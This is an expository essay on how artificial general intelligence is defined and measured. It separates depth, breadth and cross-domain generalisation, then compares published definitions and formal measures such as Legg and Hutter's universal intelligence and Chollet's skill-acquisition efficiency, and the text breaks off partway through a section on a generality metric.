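# Depth in one domain and generalisation across domains as separate axes of artificial general intelligence, and how each can be tested

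## What does it mean to call a machine's intelligence general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle many kinds of problem, as a person can. Researchers have no agreed definition of it, partly because people use the word "general" for different properties. Some mean that a machine performs at the level of human experts, some that it can already do many things, and others that it can become competent in a subject that is new to it. A machine can have one of these properties without the others, so good evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

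### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which discusses how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off arms races. Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. By Gubrud's definition, such a machine need not be conscious or work as a brain does, as long as it can do the job.

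The phrase arose again, independently, a few years later. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested it for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates it to "2002 or so". Goertzel recalls that the working title had been "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. He and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, also disliked "strong AI", because philosophers already used that term for a claim about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Goertzel and Pennachin published the book in 2006 as *Artificial General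 Intelligence*.

The editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, wanted a name that would set their work apart from most of the field. In their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they used "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. They granted that some of these programs were extremely successful. General intelligence meant acquiring and applying knowledge in a variety of domains. A domain is a field of tasks that share knowledge, rules and methods, such as chess, contract law or organic chemistry. A later paper, *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), offers a practical sign that a system is narrow. After a small change to the context or the task specification, a person usually has to reprogram the system before it works as well as it did.

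The book also contained a fuller definition, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, which requires more than variety. Under this definition, AGI systems should also be able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. In Gubrud's definition, only the word "acquire" suggests this; the rest is mostly about matching the human brain and being useful nearly everywhere. The term has therefore covered several ideas from the beginning. Nobody at the time had much reason to separate them, because no machine came close to any of them except in narrow fields.

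Its inventors did not think that generality could ever be complete, either. Goertzel concedes that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that evolution equipped humans to be quick at vision, language and social life, but that most people do poorly at estimating probabilities in the abstract. Generality is a matter of degree, and it is always relative to some range of problems, whether or not the speaker says which.

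### Depth, breadth and generalisation

Depth is how well a system performs within one domain, up to and beyond the level of human experts. The standard example is a chess engine, which beats every human player but cannot play draughts or read a lease.

Breadth is the number of domains a system can already handle, regardless of how it came to handle them. For example, an assistant might be able to draft a polite letter, explain what a deposit is, convert a recipe to metric units, say what a catalyst does, and handle similarly easy requests across fifty fields. It has breadth but very little depth, because no expert in any of those fields would ask its advice. The best current models can do much more than this.

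Cross-domain generalisation is the ability to become competent in a domain that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. For example, a newcomer to a games club may never have seen any of the games on the shelf. Whichever game the members choose, the newcomer reads the rules, loses a few times, and plays decently by the end of the evening. The newcomer arrived with no depth in any of these games and no breadth across them, but with the capacity to acquire both.

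AAAI (2010), the main American society for AI research, held a competition in Atlanta in which programs received formal descriptions of games they had not seen before and had to play them without human help. The programmers could not write in a strategy for a particular game, as Deep Blue's had done, because they did not know which games would come up. They did know that every task would be a game and what notation would describe it. A program that can play any game in that notation has generalised across games, but not to other domains such as contract law. A claim that a system generalises should therefore specify the range of domains it covers.

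The words "nor its developers" make the definition stricter. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. Suppose an engineer learns that a test will include backgammon and writes backgammon strategy into a program that has never played a game. The program then plays its first game well. This counts as generalisation if the situation only has to be new to the system, but not under the stricter standard, which Chollet calls "developer-aware", because the engineer adapted the program to backgammon beforehand.

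Depth and generalisation can now serve as the two sides of a table.

| | Low cross-domain generalisation | High cross-domain generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low depth | An assistant whose developers trained it to do easy things in fifty fields | A newcomer who soon plays any game on the shelf passably |
| High depth | A chess engine that beats every human and plays nothing else | A chess grandmaster who retrains in law, later in chemistry, and becomes expert in both |

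Depth and generalisation are not perfectly independent, because generalising means becoming competent in a new domain, and competence is itself a modest amount of depth. Above that low minimum, the two can vary freely.

The table has no row or column for breadth, which is easily mistaken for generalisation. A user who tries the assistant on ten subjects in an afternoon will see it cope with each one, as the newcomer would, but these subjects are new only to the conversation, because the developers covered them months ago. The ten answers don't distinguish a system that learned to handle unfamiliar fields from one whose training happened to include all ten. The two systems differ in their training history, and testing them on a fifty-first field that nobody had thought of would reveal the difference.

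This confusion appears in both popular and technical writing. *AGI as Second Being* (2025), a philosophical paper, criticises the public for treating wide coverage as nearly the same thing as intelligence. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) usefully separates how capable a system is from how widely its capability extends, and calls the two "largely orthogonal". But it uses "generality" and "breadth" as synonyms for the latter, which it defines as the spread of contexts in which a system is already intelligent, regardless of how the system came to handle them.

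Researchers disagree about whether language models are general. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AI became general once it had language. Developers trained these models to predict the next word of a text, and the models turned out to do many things for which nobody had directly trained them. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. The two can agree on how the models were made and still disagree about whether reading about a subject during training counts as preparation for it. If it does not, the models have been generalising for years. If it does, much of what looks like generalisation is breadth, and a convincing demonstration would need a field that the training text hardly covers.

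### How success on one axis passes for success on the other

People often take great skill in one domain as a sign of general intelligence because this is a reasonable inference about humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it, and Chollet argues that we can safely infer an ability to learn many other things in the same way. The inference fails for a machine because it may not have acquired its skill through such an ability. As Chollet points out, developers can give a machine almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

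This also helps explain an old dispute in AI. Each time a program mastered something that had seemed to require intelligence, critics said that it was not really thinking, and researchers complained that the critics kept changing the standard. Chollet largely sides with the critics. The intelligence on display in a chess program belonged mostly to the people who wrote it, and the program was a product of that intelligence.

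The same rule is misleading when applied to breadth. A person competent in fifty fields would have to be an extraordinary learner, because each field takes years to learn and a human life is short. A training run can include the literature of all fifty fields at once, so a model's competence in that many fields is much weaker evidence that it learns well.

The opposite mistake is to demand depth as proof of generality. Musser observes that people have lately come to conflate generality with superhuman intelligence, although a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were, on his account, general but barely articulate. If general intelligence required superhuman performance, the newcomer at the games club would lack it, as would nearly everyone else.

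Whether depth or generalisation matters depends on what one wants to know. A hospital that buys a program to read one type of scan needs only depth. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right measure when performing that task, as specified, is the whole aim. A government that wants to know whether a system could take over work that does not exist yet needs evidence of generalisation, which expert-level scores in existing fields do not provide, however many there are. Public statements seldom make clear which property the speaker means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, nor Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a definition or a test when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

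### The vocabulary of testing

Most evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare systems because every system faces the same tasks and the tests are easy to repeat. Developers also know what they are aiming at, which helps them make progress but makes it harder to infer general ability from a score. Adding more tasks does not solve this problem. As Chollet points out, developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one, so a longer list tests more skills without testing the ability to acquire a new one.

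Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can inflate the system's score, much as a leaked exam paper can inflate students' marks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or even its format may score higher than they would on unseen data.

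The usual defence is a held-out test, whose tasks the testers keep from the system and its developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the American standards agency NIST announced a programme of this kind in July 2026, with data that developers cannot reach. But a developer can train a system on contract law for a year without seeing any of a test's secret questions on the subject. A good score then shows that the system did not memorise the answers, but not that it could cope with a domain for which nobody had prepared it. To test that, the testers have to hold out the whole domain.

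A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its maximum, so that it no longer separates them. This can mean that the systems have mastered the domain, or that the questions were too easy to show how much the systems still differ.

Scores also need a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test. Without one, according to NAAIMES, it is hard to tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. The choice of group determines what the comparison can show. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. That is a reasonable standard for ordinary human ability but the wrong one for depth, since a system could beat the typical adult on questions of contract law and still be a very poor lawyer.

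Finally, tests are seldom run on a model alone. They also involve a harness, the software that controls the model's memory, its tools and the number of turns it may take. The same model may do better with a harness that preserves its notes between turns than with one that discards them. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because that is what people will use, but they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. A harness can also weaken claims about generalisation. If engineers write it after seeing what the tasks are like, they build some of their own understanding of the domain into it, so the test no longer measures performance in a domain the developers had not prepared for.

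## Which definitions of AGI ask for depth, which for breadth, and which for learning something new?

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper from Google DeepMind, examines nine definitions of AGI, draws six principles from them, and presents a table that rates systems on performance and generality. The definitions differ in what they require. Legg and Goertzel described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which requires human breadth at ordinary human depth. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, asked for a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", and such a system could start out unable to do any of them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several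 months, which mostly tests commercial skill.

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig put the most weight on breadth when they argued in 2023 for calling language models AGI. They relied largely on how many topics the models could discuss and how many kinds of task they could do. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough, because a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

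### The Levels of AGI

Two of the six principles directly concern depth and generality. A definition should cover both performance and generality, and it should include cognitive tasks and what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional. The other four principles concern measurement. A definition should assess what a system can do, regardless of how it works, so it should not require consciousness or resemblance to the brain. A system only has to demonstrate an ability, since the law or public opinion might prevent its use in practice. Test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. A definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

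Each stage is a level of performance and can apply to a narrow or a general system. The examples below date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues describe the placements as approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
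| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
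| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so Competent English writing means writing at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn that level in the general column. The language models of September 2023 could write a short essay or a simple program at the Competent level. Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI because they were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy.

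This scale is a usable measure of depth, although a single system can be hard to place on it. Dall-E 2 counted as Expert because it drew better than most people can, but it did not reach the next level because it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Morris and colleagues add that it might only have been Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

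### What the table leaves open

This table has six levels for performance but only two for generality. A system that is Competent in four domains and one that is Competent in forty may both count as narrow. The same model can also appear in both columns. The language models of 2023 were rated Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple coding, but Emerging AGI across all tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI, although Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall.

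Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong in the test, what share a system must pass, and whether any are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are uneven too. They doubt that any list of tasks could be complete, so they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. These positions are sensible, but they provide no unit for measuring breadth. Translation from French and translation from Spanish could count as one task or two, and a system's generality would depend on the choice. Burnell and colleagues, in DeepMind's follow-up, propose a taxonomy of cognitive abilities, which is a start on such a list.

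A more serious difficulty is that the general column combines breadth with the ability to learn. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches the required performance, which is breadth, but they include learning new skills among those tasks. Suppose testers choose a hundred tasks, one of which is learning an unfamiliar skill, and set the pass mark at ninety. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on ninety-five tasks but fails the learning task would count as Competent AGI, and so would one that passes ninety-five including the learning task. Only the second system could take up a job that nobody had thought of when the testers wrote the list.

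Morris and colleagues include learning for a good reason: developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every possible use. That reason supports making the learning task compulsory, but they are inconsistent about whether it should be. In their principles, they describe metacognitive abilities as prerequisites for generality, but when they discuss testing, they leave open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks. The living benchmark helps only partly, because a new task may not come from a new domain.

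The same problem affects how they classify other people's definitions. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. Shanahan's does not fit on this scale, because a machine that can learn whatever people can learn might perform far below the 50th percentile on every task on its first day and far above it a year later.

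### Finer scales of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on the work of Morris and colleagues but argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasts of an agent's impact need to account for the degree. Their scale runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5. An agent at G.1, where they place AlphaGo, masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that ability even to closely related domains. An agent at G.2 masters a family of similar tasks, and Waymo's self-driving cars qualify because driving combines many such tasks. An agent at G.3 works across domains that require different cognitive abilities, as ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. G.4 requires success in most human cognitive domains, and G.5 in all of them.

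The scale improves on two columns, but it is coarsest in the range that includes language models. G.3 could include both a model that handles three or four domains and one that handles just under half of everything people do. The scale also doesn't measure depth, because it attaches no percentile to "mastery" or "successfully operate". More importantly, it mostly counts the domains a system already covers. It mentions the ability to transfer skills only at G.1, as something systems at that level lack, and no higher level requires it. A developer could in principle take a system from G.3 to G.5 by training it on one domain after another. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, reproduces the scale as a reply to the narrow-or-general column. It also mistakenly credits Morris and colleagues with five gradations of generality, when those are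 levels of performance.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates learning from breadth. It describes a system by its breadth, depth, plasticity and continuity. Breadth is the range of conditions over which the system acts effectively, and depth is how well it performs within that range. Plasticity is the capacity to acquire or revise a skill when the existing ones fall short. The monograph measures it by how much experience, time, computation, supervision and risk the adaptation involves. If two robots learn to open a type of door equally reliably, but one needs ten attempts and the other ten thousand, they have equal depth at this task but very different plasticity. Continuity is whether the improvement lasts and helps with later tasks.

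The Shanghai team wrote this for robots, whose practice takes time and can break things, but the distinctions also apply to software. A chatbot that learns a new card game in one conversation and forgets it by the next has plasticity without continuity, which the team calls episodic adaptation. If a system handles an unfamiliar situation using only its existing skills, without learning anything, the team calls that direct transfer.

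Plasticity is not quite the same as cross-domain generalisation, because a robot that quickly adjusts its grip to a heavier load is learning inside a domain it already handles. The Shanghai team similarly warns that fast learning within a narrow family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth. It also counts human demonstrations and manual adjustments among the resources a system needs to adapt, so that the system isn't credited with learning its engineers did.

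### Paid work and unknown problems

Economically valuable work can serve as the list of tasks that Morris and colleagues left out. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition requires depth, because the systems must outperform humans, and breadth, because they must do so at most valuable work. It does not require them to learn. Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be measured, but they point out that it may miss parts of intelligence with no clear price, such as artistic creativity.

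The words "highly autonomous" add a requirement separate from depth and breadth. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a forum post, distinguishes contributing to many tasks from completing a task with little outside help. A calculator helps with accountancy, engineering and shopping but can't do any of them alone. Morris and colleagues exclude autonomy from their definition and rate it on a separate scale, because people may build a very capable system and choose not to let it act alone.

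Small changes in wording can greatly change how much depth or breadth a definition requires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the economic definition with "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in expert surveys that describes systems able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Matching a typical practitioner requires much less depth than outperforming humans, and counting professions measures breadth differently from counting economic value. The same review concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences like these. OpenAI has also varied its wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which names no tasks. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's revised principles put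 less weight on AGI and more on the present.

Goertzel and Pennachin require a system to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. Their definition is close to the reverse of the charter's, because it requires learning but sets no standard of performance. It is also looser than Chollet's developer-aware standard, because the developers may have known about the problems in advance.

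Goertzel's assessment of a recent model shows how much the two definitions differ. Musser reports that OpenAI described AGI as possibly here or imminent when it released its model Astra in September 2026. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Speed has economic value, so it could count as outperforming a human under the charter's definition. Under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, speed doesn't matter unless the system is also quick to learn what it was never built to do.

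In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes two routes by which an agent could meet Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. On the task-based route, developers optimise the agent specifically for each task. On the generalisation-based route, the agent can understand new tasks with little or no training on those specific tasks.

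Suppose a company takes the task-based route through a thousand occupations, collecting data and training its system for each one until the system outperforms people in nearly all of them. The company has then built AGI by the charter's definition. If a new occupation appears, the company has to collect data and train the system again, whereas an agent from the generalisation-based route could start learning the job by itself. The task-based system could still meet the charter's definition for years, provided the company trains it for new work as fast as the economy creates it.

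### The case against generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the field should give up generality as its goal. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks immediately or only to learn them, and by scope, which ranges from anything at all to the important things that humans can do. This sorting is close to the distinction between breadth and learning, but it has no axis for depth.

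They argue that humans seem general only because we cannot see our own blind spots. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, they hold that evolution made us good at some things and poor at others. As evidence, they cite Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. An ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily, so they conclude that even the best human adaptation to chess is not objectively good.

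The chess example does not support the conclusion. It shows that human depth in chess stops well below what machines can reach. Generalisation is about whether people can become competent at a game that evolution never prepared them for, and millions have. Echolocation, which is also mentioned, is a better example because other animals do it well and humans cannot.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied to LeCun in December 2025. They said that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides assume different amounts of time, memory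 and data, and each may be right under its own assumption. The Shanghai team avoids the dispute by requiring anyone who claims generality to specify a resource budget, a scope and a performance standard.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that, roughly, no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose a program is given the first three of four coin tosses and must predict the fourth. There are sixteen possible sequences, and each opening of three tosses occurs in exactly two of them, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so every prediction rule is right in eight cases out of sixteen. A rule such as "repeat the third toss" gains an advantage only if some sequences are more common than others.

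The theorem counts against a machine that is best at everything. It is a much weaker objection to definitions with a human scope, because the problems people face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless mark the definition of Morris and colleagues as "not feasible", because they argue that finite resources cannot produce strong direct performance over so wide a range. But Competent AGI requires only 50th-percentile performance on most human cognitive tasks, which is far less demanding than strong performance on an infinite list of tasks.

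Their practical argument is stronger. A system that must divide its capacity among unrelated tasks may do each of them worse, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. They doubt that a machine built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and *Physical AI* cites the Open X-Embodiment project, in which training across different robots improved performance. How much depth a system loses by gaining breadth therefore has to be measured, and the answer may differ between pairs of domains.

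Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a replacement, defined as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. Such a system need not do everything at once, so the definition does not require breadth at the outset. It does require very wide generalisation that ends in superhuman depth, which is more than most definitions of AGI require, so it retreats from generality less than the paper's title suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues say it most resembles Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they object to calling either one general.

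They prefer a definition based on learning to one based on doing, partly because learning seems easier to measure. They argue that testing whether a system can do everything requires an ever-growing set of benchmarks, while adaptation can be tested by measuring how fast the system adapts. But that speed depends on which tasks the tester picks and on what the system already knew, so the lack of a task list is a problem for their definition too. They also don't define "useful".

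In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) objects to defining AGI as human-level performance over a range of tasks, which he finds intuitive but centred on humans and hard to quantify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a definition of this type in *A Definition of AGI*, where the standard is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Bennett treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A scientist has to choose which questions matter, plan and carry out useful experiments, work out what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and use what is already known. A scientist is a sensible standard because research consists largely of problems that nobody has yet solved.

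Bennett also denies that intelligence belongs to software alone. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who judge whether the behaviour succeeds. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result even if f₁ stays the same, so a claim about only the software means little. This supports testing the whole system, including its harness, under stated conditions.

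His way of ranking systems is harder to use. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. If one system can learn law and chess, and another can learn chemistry and chess, neither ranks above the other. A machine that makes discoveries no scientist could make would not rank above scientists either if it could not learn one routine thing that they learn.

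### The definitions compared

In the table below, breadth means what a system must be able to do at the outset, before any further learning.

| Definition | Depth required | Breadth required at the outset | Learning something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | No stated level | A variety of domains | Required, for problems unknown to the system when its makers built it |
| Shanahan | No stated level | None | Required, over as broad a range of tasks as a human's |
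| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans | Most economically valuable work | Not mentioned |
| High-level machine intelligence | A typical human | Most human professions | Not mentioned |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | Among the tasks, but perhaps not compulsory |
| G.5, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Success, with no stated percentile | All human cognitive domains | Not mentioned |
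| Generalisation-based route, from Ngo | Doing well, with no stated percentile | A broad range of cognitive tasks | Required, with little or no task-specific training |
| Physical AGI, from *Physical AI* | Comparable to capable humans | Many real-world domains | Required, and the gains must last |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, from Goldfeder and colleagues | Better than humans, after adapting | None | Required, for any human task and for useful tasks beyond human ability |
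| Artificial scientist, from Bennett | No stated level | None stated | Required, at least as generally as a human scientist |

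## Can depth and generality be measured as two separate numbers?

A formula for general intelligence has to specify how much depth makes up for a lack of breadth, and whether learning counts for more than either, while a definition in words can leave this open. The best-known formulas differ on these points, and some use one number where two seem necessary.

### One score over all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Almost any game, problem or test fits this format. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays a dollar if the agent correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head is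 best if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps track of past tosses can do better if they are heavily biased.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

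Environments must be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would earn no credit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

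Playing chess well is not enough to score highly on this measure. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that earned the most reward. That learner can exploit simple regularities in many environments, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess.

Very different profiles can add up to the same total, so the total alone can't show whether an agent is a specialist or a generalist. Suppose only three environments matter. One has a complexity of 2 bits and so a weight of 1/4, and the other two have 3 bits and a weight of 1/8 each. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/4. A mediocre generalist that earns 1/2 in all three scores 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16, which is also 1/4.

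Depth in a complicated domain also hardly affects the score. If the shortest description of chess took 300 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−300). As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The formula doesn't separate learning from preparation either, because V counts reward the same way whether the agent worked out what to do or its developers built the answer in.

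The choice of reference computer also matters. Switching to another one changes K by at most a constant number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But K is an exponent here, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight about a millionfold. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct, for any computable policy, a weighting dominated by an environment that gives no further reward once an agent departs from that policy. They prove that, with suitable weights, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, including one that repeats the same action forever. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless somebody finds a natural reference computer.

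K also cannot be computed exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) still tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that this was not straightforward.

### Skill divided by what it cost

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence and defines intelligence relative to a chosen scope of tasks. For example, people are quite good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest, so they can do well at one task and poorly at a closely related one.

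A program that stores situations from a video game, with a good move for each, illustrates Chollet's point that developers can supply skill through training data. In a new situation, the program makes the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored examples, it can master any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. More data make it more skilful, but they do not change how far a situation can differ from the stored ones before the program fails.

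Chollet therefore divides by what the system was given. The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is the average, over those tasks, of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E).

For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such curricula, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill scores lower.

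The other three terms all refer to the shortest program that solves the task at level θ, and each is a fraction of that program's length:

- P, for priors, is the part of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies.
- E, for experience, is the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, added up step by step. A slow learner has to receive the same information repeatedly, so its total is higher and can exceed 1.
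- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the part of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these. Chollet gives the example of a program that learns to label points on a line. In training, it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet infers that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping extra information, which the shortest account of the past may discard. This is in tension with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor.

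In an example with invented numbers, two systems reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. The faster learner accumulates E = 0.5, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The slower one accumulates E = 1.1, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A chess engine whose makers wrote the whole solution into it has P = 1 and GD = 0, so it scores zero on chess no matter how well it plays.

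Chollet's formula is much closer to a measure of learning than universal intelligence is, but it still gives only one number. Because it multiplies by skill, a less efficient system can tie with a more efficient one by having more skill. Chollet's remedy is to compare systems only at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach, which holds depth constant instead of measuring it. The highest skill a system can reach on a task is a separate quantity, which Chollet calls its potential. A tester could report it alongside efficiency.

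Nobody can calculate the formula or its parts exactly because, like K, they depend on shortest programs. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to research and test design. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

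### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) designed a measure with two numbers in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They wanted to describe a single person, animal or program without comparing it to a population.

An obvious measure of generality, how much an agent's scores vary between tests, can mislead. In their opening example, two agents take six tests and both average 0.625. The variance of the first agent's scores is only 0.016, while the second agent's is 0.203 because it failed two tests completely, so the first looks more general. But the first agent misses questions at every level of difficulty, because it gets everything in one domain wrong. The second consistently gets easy questions right, and its performance drops sharply as questions become harder.

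Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. Difficulty differs from the complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula. As Legg and Hutter note, an extremely complex environment can still be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The calculation begins with a curve. Let h be difficulty, and let ψ(h) be the agent's average success on items of difficulty h, from 0 to 1. Four quantities follow:

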